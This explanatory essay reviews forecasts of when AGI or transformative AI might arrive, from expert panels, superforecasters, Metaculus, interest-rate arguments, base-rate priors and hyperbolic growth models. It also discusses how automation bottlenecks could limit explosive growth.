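The superforecasters who gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 had just taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They worked first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

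For questions about distant years, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what other forecasters would answer and those who came closest scored best. If the others are well informed and trying to be right, a good guess at their answer should also be close to the truth. But a participant who thinks the probability is 40% and expects the others to settle on 20% does best by predicting 20%, so the scoring doesn't penalize a mistake that everyone shares.

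The table gives the median answers. The last three rows come from the follow-up survey that the institute sent out after the tournament.

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which "advanced AI" is as likely as not | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
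| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| 15% growth in a year, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| 15% growth in a year, by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

The superforecasters' predictions seem contradictory, with AI more likely than not by 2060 but very unlikely by 2070. Part of the explanation is that "advanced AI" meant a single system that passes four tests. It must hold a two-hour conversation without being exposed as a machine by people trying to do so, answer questions from many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to replace most workers.

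The superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question are harder to reconcile with the 13%. A straight line between their answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% by 2070. Both figures can be right only if there is a roughly 29% chance that Bostrom will by then have accepted something as AGI that falls short of the survey's definition.

The growth forecasts are inconsistent. If growth reaches 15% by 2070, it has also reached 15% by 2100, so each person's probability for 2100 should be at least as high as their probability for 2070, and the group's median should be too. In all three groups, the median for 2100 was lower. The 2070 question presented such growth as a definition of transformative AI, while the 2100 question was only about output, so the mention of AI may have raised people's answers for 2070.

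The follow-up survey also asked whether people agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072. About 38% of superforecasters agreed, although only 26% had put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher. Among experts the figures were 61% and 36%, and in both groups the gap is too large for the two extra years to explain.

Participants in the follow-up survey earned nothing for accuracy and answered without their teams. The 13% and 3.8% are therefore the estimates made with the least care in the exercise, although they are the only ones that directly concern 2070. The tournament's own AI forecasts are limited by small samples. Only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

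Over months of argument in the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. People who expected advanced AI early cited recent progress and the chance that a war would start an arms race. Those who expected it late thought that training data might run out or that the last part of the problem would be the hardest, and some considered the possibility that humanity lives in a simulation where nobody can build AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts.

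### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now runs a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. Because the same people stay on the panel, the institute can see when individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts cannot do because it emails a new list of authors for each survey.

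The panel's eighth survey, or "wave", ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on the market that does two things:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job;
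- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is a lower bar than HLMI, because it leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost more than people. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance of AGI by a given year, which for 2065 is 80% × 75% = 60%.

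| By | Chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Interpolating linearly between the last two rows gives about a 63% chance of AGI by 2070. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century.

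Multiplying medians gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 90% chance of arriving before 2100, and, if it does, a 90%, 75% and 50% chance of arriving by 2065. The medians are 80% and 75%, which multiply to 60%, but the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2065 are 54%, 60% and 45%, with a median of 54%. The error disappears if the experts most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely, so 60% is probably close.

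A larger complication is that the experts gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not the probability that it would exist. Panelists might take years to agree that it exists, or they might accept a system that doesn't meet the definition. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after critics pointed out that it had presented guesses about what the panel would say as if they were probabilities of the event.

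Superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The two sets of forecasts cover different events and come from many different people, but superforecasters can no longer be described as more cautious than specialists.

The same wave included a question about how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank at least as high as agriculture, well above the roughly 20% chance they gave AGI by then. Some of the gap may arise because one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians. The rest makes sense if AI can change the world that much without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, as the idea of transformative AI allows.

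Two later waves have not updated the AGI dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth, which ended in June, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which ended on 7 July. The tenth helps explain the tournament's odd pair of figures for 2070. Even when experts imagined that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical work, their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Someone with these expectations could give AGI a fair chance by 2070 and still consider 15% growth very unlikely.

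### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, and it ranks users by accuracy. In the second half of 2026, its median date for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036. A lognormal curve, a common shape for waiting times, fitted to those three dates gives about a 95% chance of such a system by 2070.

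To count, a system must pass four tests: a demanding conversation test, a knowledge test, a programming test, and a test in which it controls a robot to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises this definition as both too strict and too loose. Robots lag behind other AI, so systems could keep failing the model car test long after AI can do most office work. But none of the tests requires a system to work on its own for weeks or have an original scientific idea, so one could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

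In 2020, the crowd's median forecast was about 50 years away. By February 2026, it was 2033, up from 2031 a year earlier, and it has since moved earlier again. The median for a separate question about a "weakly general" AI, which needs no robot, has also moved a lot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it went from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. It is now September 2027.

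Metaculus forecasters also expect the first superintelligence about 28 months after the weakly general system. Counting from September 2027, that would be January 2030, ten months before their median date for the general system. Medians do not add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, but a forecast that puts superintelligence before the general system suggests that the forecasters have no settled view of the sequence.

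Rankings give forecasters little incentive to be accurate about distant events such as AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) can stay open until December 2199, so someone who expects AGI in 2090 will never collect the points for being right. 80,000 Hours says its respondents also seem to be unusually interested in AI. Metaculus' good record on elections and economic data comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years.

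### AI safety leaders and company leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of a private conference on existential risk polled people due to attend. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports 59 responses. Respondents were asked when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers used it. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of this by 2033, and nobody's 50% date was later than 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

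This wording is very close to the AI Impacts question on full automation of labour, for which researchers gave 2116. Leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs would bring the date forward, but probably not by 83 years, so most of the difference must come from who answered. One commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, so they seldom become leaders in it. Respondents also gained nothing from being accurate. The survey does show how soon the people who shape the priorities of AI safety expect to need results.

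A poll in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* found similar dates. The median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, and they were 90% confident that it would come by 2040.

Company leaders give the earliest dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, quotes two statements by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later, he said that AI systems would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that Altman's rivals expected this sooner than he did. According to Sanders, by December 2026 Altman was telling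 interviewers that he could not confidently predict even 2029.

The company leaders all need investors, customers and talented staff, and predicting AGI within a few years helps attract all three. If the date passes without AGI, they lose some credibility but keep the money. People who expected AGI in 2090 would also have been less likely to choose to run these companies. However, the leaders see new models months before anyone else, and in Todd's comparison their forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. That record covers 18 months, so it is better evidence about forecasts for 2027 than about the "almost certainly" that Amodei attached to 2030.

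### What interest rates imply

Investors in government bonds that mature decades from now have far more at stake than any panel. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that the prices of these bonds show that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years (by 2053 to 2073). "EMH" stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know.

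Their argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will mean less to them then. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases lenders demand a higher rate. A standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + (θ × growth) + yearly chance of extinction

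where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 20%, the rate would be 21%. If growth stayed at 2% but AI brought a 5% chance of extinction every year, it would be 8%.

A long-term rate is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect along the way. If they were sure that 20% growth would begin in 20 years, the 30-year rate would be

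(20 × 3% + 10 × 21%) ÷ 30 = 9%

Long-term real rates in 2023 were far below that. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong about it. Anyone who thinks markets are wrong can try to profit, for example by borrowing for decades at today's low rates.

Schukraft reports that the essay won one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, in Open Philanthropy's contest. He also warns that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. The three economists developed the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

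Low interest rates are much better evidence against near-certainty that AI will transform the economy than against a moderate probability of it. In the example above, a promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays normal and 7 cents if AI transforms the economy. An investor who thinks the two futures equally likely will pay 24 cents, which is a rate of 4.8%. With a 13% chance of transformation, the price is 36 cents and the rate is 3.4%, barely above the normal 3%. Changes in government debt or central-bank policy could easily hide a difference that small.

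The argument also depends on AI causing either extinction or explosive growth. If the panel's experts are right that growth would reach only 5%, the formula gives an interest rate of 6% in those years, and AGI could be quite likely without affecting bond prices much. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The formula assumes that each extra dollar is worth less to richer people, but if AI created new goods that people badly wanted, such as a cure for ageing, they might save more to afford them.

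Other critics doubt the argument about extinction. A person who fears the end of the world could borrow heavily and spend the money, but would be ruined if the world survived, so planning for survival may be wiser. Few people seem to behave as the theory requires. Traders also have little reason to bet on transformation, because they would already be rich or dead when their winnings arrived.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a force that would push interest rates up sooner. If AI replaces workers, the income from their labour goes to whoever controls the AI, and in the paper's model richer households control more of it. Households therefore compete to build wealth before the AI arrives, and lenders charge more to part with their capital. One-year rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16%. Actual rates have been far below that,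 so either most households do not expect such AI soon or they do not expect wealth to decide who controls it.

If investors think about transformative AI, bond yields should rise when a company releases a surprisingly good model. Economists had found that long-term US yields fell around releases by leading laboratories. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces this result but finds that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The combined effect of both kinds of release is hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may be reacting to the race between open and closed models, but so far bond prices do not give a usable date for AGI.

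### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that when forecasts are this far apart, people should spread their probability over a wide range of years instead of picking a side, as most do. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume that many equally capable people are wrong. His second is that many of those people have wide ranges themselves, which listeners miss because they remember only a single year.

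Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, known for predicting early dates. In the forecast Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030. He put 10% on the following year and 10% on dates after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen, which Ord considers a better summary than "four years". The project has since moved its dates earlier.

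Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his probability, runs from 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126. He gives no probability for 2070, but it would be about 75% if, after 2038, each doubling of the time since 2026 added the same amount of probability.

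Some of the disagreement that Ord relies on comes from differences in definition and date, and a distribution wide enough to cover all of it would give weight to outdated opinions. But forecasts made in 2026 still differ. The safety leaders' median is 2033 and the expert panel's is about 2057, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and the safety leaders' includes it. These differences still support a wide range, although 100 years may be wider than current opinion requires.

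The middle half of the 59 safety leaders' 50% dates fell between 2031 and 2036. These dates are close together, but each is only the midpoint of one person's probability distribution, and that person may have put a good deal of probability on the 2040s or later.

Ord is mainly interested in how people should act on such a forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance that the AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, when they would be least ready, but he also defends slow projects such as founding a research field. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to write,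 publish and have an effect has roughly a four-in-five chance of being in time.

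## Dates worked out from base rates and long-run economic growth

Ord spread his forecast over many decades because well-informed people disagree about AI. Two other methods avoid this disagreement by ignoring how AI works. Forecasters can count how long people have been trying to build AGI and compare that effort with similar projects, or they can extend long-run growth in population and economic output into the future. Open Philanthropy published influential versions of both methods in 2020 and 2021.

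### Laplace's rule

The base-rate method goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely another sunrise should seem to a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, so after n sunrises the chance of another is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this reasoning to AGI, by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He pictured someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and has since received only yearly reports on the effort going into AI and on whether anyone has succeeded. Every year so far has been a failure, so Laplace's rule gives the next year a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2). After the 65 failed years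 from 1956 to 2020, that is 1 in 67. The chance of failing in every year up to 2036 is

66/67 × 67/68 × … × 81/82 = 66/82 ≈ 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The same calculation gives 43% by 2070.

Davidson rejected these figures because Laplace's rule would have given absurd results in 1956: a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The rule doesn't account for how seldom ambitious research succeeds at once. The 91% also depends on the arbitrary choice to count in years. Counting in months raises it to 99%, and counting in two-year periods lowers it to 83%.

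He therefore replaced the initial one half with a much lower chance. If the first year's chance is 1 in 300, the chance after n failed years is 1 ÷ (n + 300). After 65 failures it is 1 in 365, and the later years multiply together as before:

| Deadline | Chance of no AGI | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 364/380 = 95.8% | 4% |
| 2070 | 364/414 = 87.9% | 12% |

On Davidson's analysis, the failure to build AGI so far can't justify much pessimism, because 65 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. People who think AGI very unlikely this century often cite this record, but a probability that low has to come from a belief, held before the research started, that AGI would take many hundreds or thousands of years.

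### Which past projects resemble AGI

The result therefore depends almost entirely on the first year's chance. Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with several groups of past projects. The table lists the estimates he drew from them and the probabilities that follow from the formula.

| Comparison | First year's chance | By 2036 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, read cautiously | 1 in 300 | 4% | 12% |
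| The same technologies, read optimistically | 1 in 50 | 12% | 30% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | 8% | 20% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% | 18% |
| All the transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | 9% | 23% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant comparison. He listed 11 great scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years, but such a list leaves out projects that failed. He tried to allow for this in his cautious reading, which gives a field a 25% chance of success in its first century. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, because AI Impacts had recorded how long they took to settle, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He used the last comparison to check the whole method. He thought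 scientists were trying to build about ten transformative technologies, and a formula that predicted several of these would succeed every decade would have to be wrong.

His preferred range, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, gives a probability of 4% to 23% by 2070. He called all his arguments for the range fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. The starting year matters less. Moving it back to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the figure for 2036 only from 4% to about 3%. Ancient technology changed so slowly that those seven millennia count as only a few hundred modern years.

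A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, called the framework "useless" because research has no clear-cut first trial to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson agreed that treating each year as a separate attempt with a constant chance of success is unrealistic, since AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. He also tried models in which AGI needs many separate achievements. If it needs 100 of them, and the chance of success in the first century stays at 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 7%. These models address the problem of unrealistic trials but still require a starting probability, which the commenter thought nobody could sensibly give.

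### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also measured the search by the total work researchers had done. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and the number of AI papers by about 11%. Roughly speaking, each year of AI research then counts as 2.6 years of an ordinary field. The 65 failed years become 166 and the 16 years to 2036 become 41, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

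1 − (299 + 166) ÷ (299 + 166 + 41) ≈ 8%

Measuring the search by the computation used in the largest training run gave 15%, because computation was growing even faster. Davidson gave calendar years, researchers and computation an initial weight of 30% each, and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's 2021 synthesis, *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses these as its base-rate figures, along with the report's 13% for 2060. Drawing a straight line between the 2060 and 2100 figures gives about 15% by 2070, and Davidson's low and high estimates give about 4% and 28%.

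Davidson pointed out that the AI of 2021 might be so far from AGI that people could rule out its arrival in the next few years. If AGI does not arrive by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI as he defined it. The method counts a year that ends just short of AGI the same as a year without any progress, so the person in isolation would have become more sceptical between 2021 and 2025, while most forecasters who could see what AI was doing moved their dates much earlier.

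The inputs have also grown faster than he expected. In his central case, the largest training run in 2036 costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 100 times as much computation as in 2020, so the run is about 20,000 times as large as GPT-3's. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth Epoch AI has measured, developers would reach that size by 2028. More attempts each year raise the chance of success by any date, so the 15% for 2070 is probably too low even if one accepts the method.

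### Why some growth curves reach infinity

Forecasts based on economic history start from one equation. Let Y be the size of something that grows, such as the world's population or its yearly output:

dY/dt = a × Y¹⁺ᵇ

Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is a × Yᵇ. Growth is therefore exponential if b is zero and hyperbolic if b is positive. Collecting the terms in Y on one side and integrating from a starting size Y₀ gives

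1 ÷ Yᵇ = 1 ÷ Y₀ᵇ − (a × b × t)

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a definite time. For 1 ÷ Yᵇ to be zero, Y must be infinite. The wait until then is

t* = 1 ÷ (a × b × Y₀ᵇ) = 1 ÷ (b × today's growth rate)

For example, an economy that is growing by 2.5% a year and has a b of 1 will reach infinity in 40 years. It doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit within 40 years. With a b of 0.1, reaching infinity takes 400 years. A forecast of this kind therefore needs only two numbers, the current growth rate and the strength of the feedback from size to growth, and a modest error in either can move the date by decades.

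### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this equation to world population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might develop better technology and so grow faster. They gathered 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and looked for the constants that fitted best. The value of b was about 1, and the curve was

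population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the formula, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, since it was both a Friday the 13th and Heinz von Foerster's birthday, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". The paper's serious purpose was to provoke debate about birth control. It argued that technology had always managed to feed everyone, so people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

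The curve matched two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of 7%, and it kept working for a while. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was slightly ahead of the formula. But the formula gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020, when the actual population was 7.8 billion. A little over 8 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026.

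World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%, and then fell by half over the next fifty years. Under the formula, it should have risen to 3% by 1994 and 14% by 2020. Because growth had been faster than required in the 1960s, total population stayed close to the forecast for decades after the growth rate began to fall.

The feedback from technology to population had stopped. For most of history, better farming fed more children, and more people had more ideas. In the last century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they have become richer, so b is no longer positive for population. No one could have predicted this from the earlier data alone, however closely the curve fitted them.

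### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth did not slow as much as population growth, so later researchers applied similar methods to output. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of output as a series of exponential "modes", each with its own constant growth rate, rather than as a smooth hyperbola. His model's average error was about 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model had more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier.

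| Mode | Output doubles every | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained the difference by supposing that the world was still partway through a slow change from farming to industry. Each mode in his table grows at least 140 times as fast as the one before. If a new mode sped growth up by a similar factor, output would double about every two weeks and grow 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see how this could happen, but noted that predictions of farming or industry made the same way would have sounded just as fantastic.

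To estimate when the next growth mode would begin, he assumed that each mode enlarges the economy by a similar amount before the next takes over. His ten dates ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on which earlier mode he used as the guide and how he counted. Three of the seven dates still in the future come before 2070, but this doesn't imply a 43% probability of a new mode by then, because the dates are different readings of the same few transitions.

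Hanson also checked what his method would have predicted from data ending in 1900. The simpler version of the model forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version in the table, which he preferred, forecast 22-fold growth and put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting when a mode will begin than how fast it will grow. Output took 19 years to double after 2000, which does not support the 6.3-year figure either.

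In a later blog post, Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, he still expected a change "within a century or so" to an economy that doubles every month or faster, and thought the switch would take less than five years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the past speed-up could be one continuous acceleration or a series of new modes. If it was continuous, a century of steady growth is evidence that the acceleration has stopped, whereas if growth comes in modes, people should expect steady growth until the next jump.

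### Roodman's model

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a hyperbolic equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when it was about $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. Roodman added random shocks to represent events like the Black Death and hoped they might make infinite output merely possible, but it remained inevitable in the model. Starting from 2019, the model's median year for infinite output is 2047, and 95% of the probability lies within 16 years of that date. If the model were right, the chance of infinite output by 2070 would be more than 97%.

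Roodman did not believe output would become infinite. He tested the model by checking how well it predicted output at each date from the earlier data. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output was higher than in at least 90% of the model's simulated histories. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a sharper break than the model's smooth curve predicts. The four most recent data points, all since 1990, were on the low side of its predictions.

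That shortfall has continued. Roodman's best-fitting line has a b of about 0.56 and requires growth of more than 6% in 2019 and about 9% in 2026, but the world economy grew by only about 3% in 2025. Keeping his b and starting from that actual growth rate gives a wait of

1 ÷ (0.56 × 0.03) ≈ 60 years

so the explosion moves from 2047 to the mid-2080s. This is a crude correction, but it shows how much the date depends on treating the slow growth of recent decades as a temporary lull. Roodman thought it might be one, since earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, but he saw no way to be sure.

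Such a model need not be rejected just because it predicts infinity. Roodman compared such models to the old equations of physics, which work well at ordinary speeds but fail near the speed of light. In his view, an infinity shows that something the model leaves out will become important before then. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they recover, his simulated explosion turned into a collapse. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a hyperbolic model can be useful up to some point before the date when it reaches infinity, just as an exponential model can describe the start of an epidemic.

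### How AI could restart the acceleration

Roodman's curve has a basis in ordinary economics. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, assumes that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, and the economy settles into steady growth. In Roodman's version, output is invested in better technology as well as in more workers, skills and machines. Suppose these four inputs each start at 1, and every generation invests enough to raise each of them by the amount of the previous output. Doubling the workers, skills and machines doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again.

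| Generation | Each input | Output | Growth over the generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9-fold |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold |

The number of workers no longer rises with output, for the same reason that von Foerster's formula failed. AI could restore this link if machines can do people's work, because companies could then build more workers and use their output to pay for still more. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that standard models usually predict explosive growth, meaning that the world economy grows by more than 30% a year, once they include AI of this kind.

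If machines do everything, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each of them produces. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, K grows at the rate s × A. With a constant A, growth is exponential, though perhaps very fast. If a larger economy also raises A, such as by paying for more research, the growth rate rises with size and b is positive. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches the same result through data that production generates and firms use to automate more tasks. There, output becomes infinite in finite time if productivity rises with output at all.

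The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one assumption can reverse these results. If doubling the machines slightly less than doubles output, growth eventually slows, and if it slightly more than doubles output, growth accelerates toward infinity. The objection is strong against models that rely on machines alone but weaker when knowledge also accumulates, because doubling machines and knowledge together can more than double output over a wide range of assumptions. However, nobody has measured those returns in an economy without human workers, and if output only slightly more than doubles, the explosion could be centuries away.

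Davidson also made an argument that needs no model. Growth has sped up greatly over history, and economists do not fully understand why, or why it has been roughly constant since 1900. He argued that people who admit this ignorance should give some probability to another acceleration, and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. The economic argument describes what would follow if AI could replace workers, but the date when it could do so has to be estimated another way.

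### Bottlenecks, slow adoption and demand

Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would cause an explosion soon, because production depends on tasks that are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links". As an illustration, take an economy with ten equally important tasks in which output is

Y = 10 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

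and each task starts at 1. If machines perform nine of the tasks without limit, nine of the fractions disappear and output rises to 10. If all the workers then move to the last task and do ten times as much of it, output rises to 100. That would be an enormous change, but growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the tenth task. Only automating that task too would remove the limit.

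Jones and Tonetti measured how automation had affected the American economy since 1950. They estimated that if businesses had never automated any further tasks after that year, 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. To decide which tasks machines had taken over, they relied on answers from ChatGPT, which they called a "heroic measurement". They then ran their model forward under two assumptions:

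- If automation continues at its historical pace across private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.
- If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060.

The year 2070 comes after the explosion in one case and before any noticeable acceleration in the other. The difference comes from how fast machines take over tasks, which AI forecasters disagree about. The results are also preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, draws on the same work for a projection that output would be only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, notes that growth in the faster case reaches 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30% by then, because Bayesian Investor thinks automation will happen earlier than Charles Jones is willing to imagine.

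Weak links may not rule out a growth explosion. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, contrasts Jones's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can still become infinite if automation spreads through the tasks quickly enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones accepts that growth would accelerate once machines had taken over the vast majority of weak links, but he claims that this takes a long time. He adds that weak links may bring the dangers forward, since someone who wants to do harm with AI needs to break only one link in the chain.

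Slow adoption would also limit growth. The hyperbolic equation assumes that every new idea immediately raises output everywhere. If firms instead need five years to put an idea to use, growth over the next five years depends only on ideas that already exist, so output at the end of that time must be finite. The same holds for each later five-year period, so output never becomes infinite. Roodman made this point but added that output could still become "stupendously big". A delay also matters more as growth speeds up, because five years is a small part of a 20-year doubling but would make a two-week doubling impossible.

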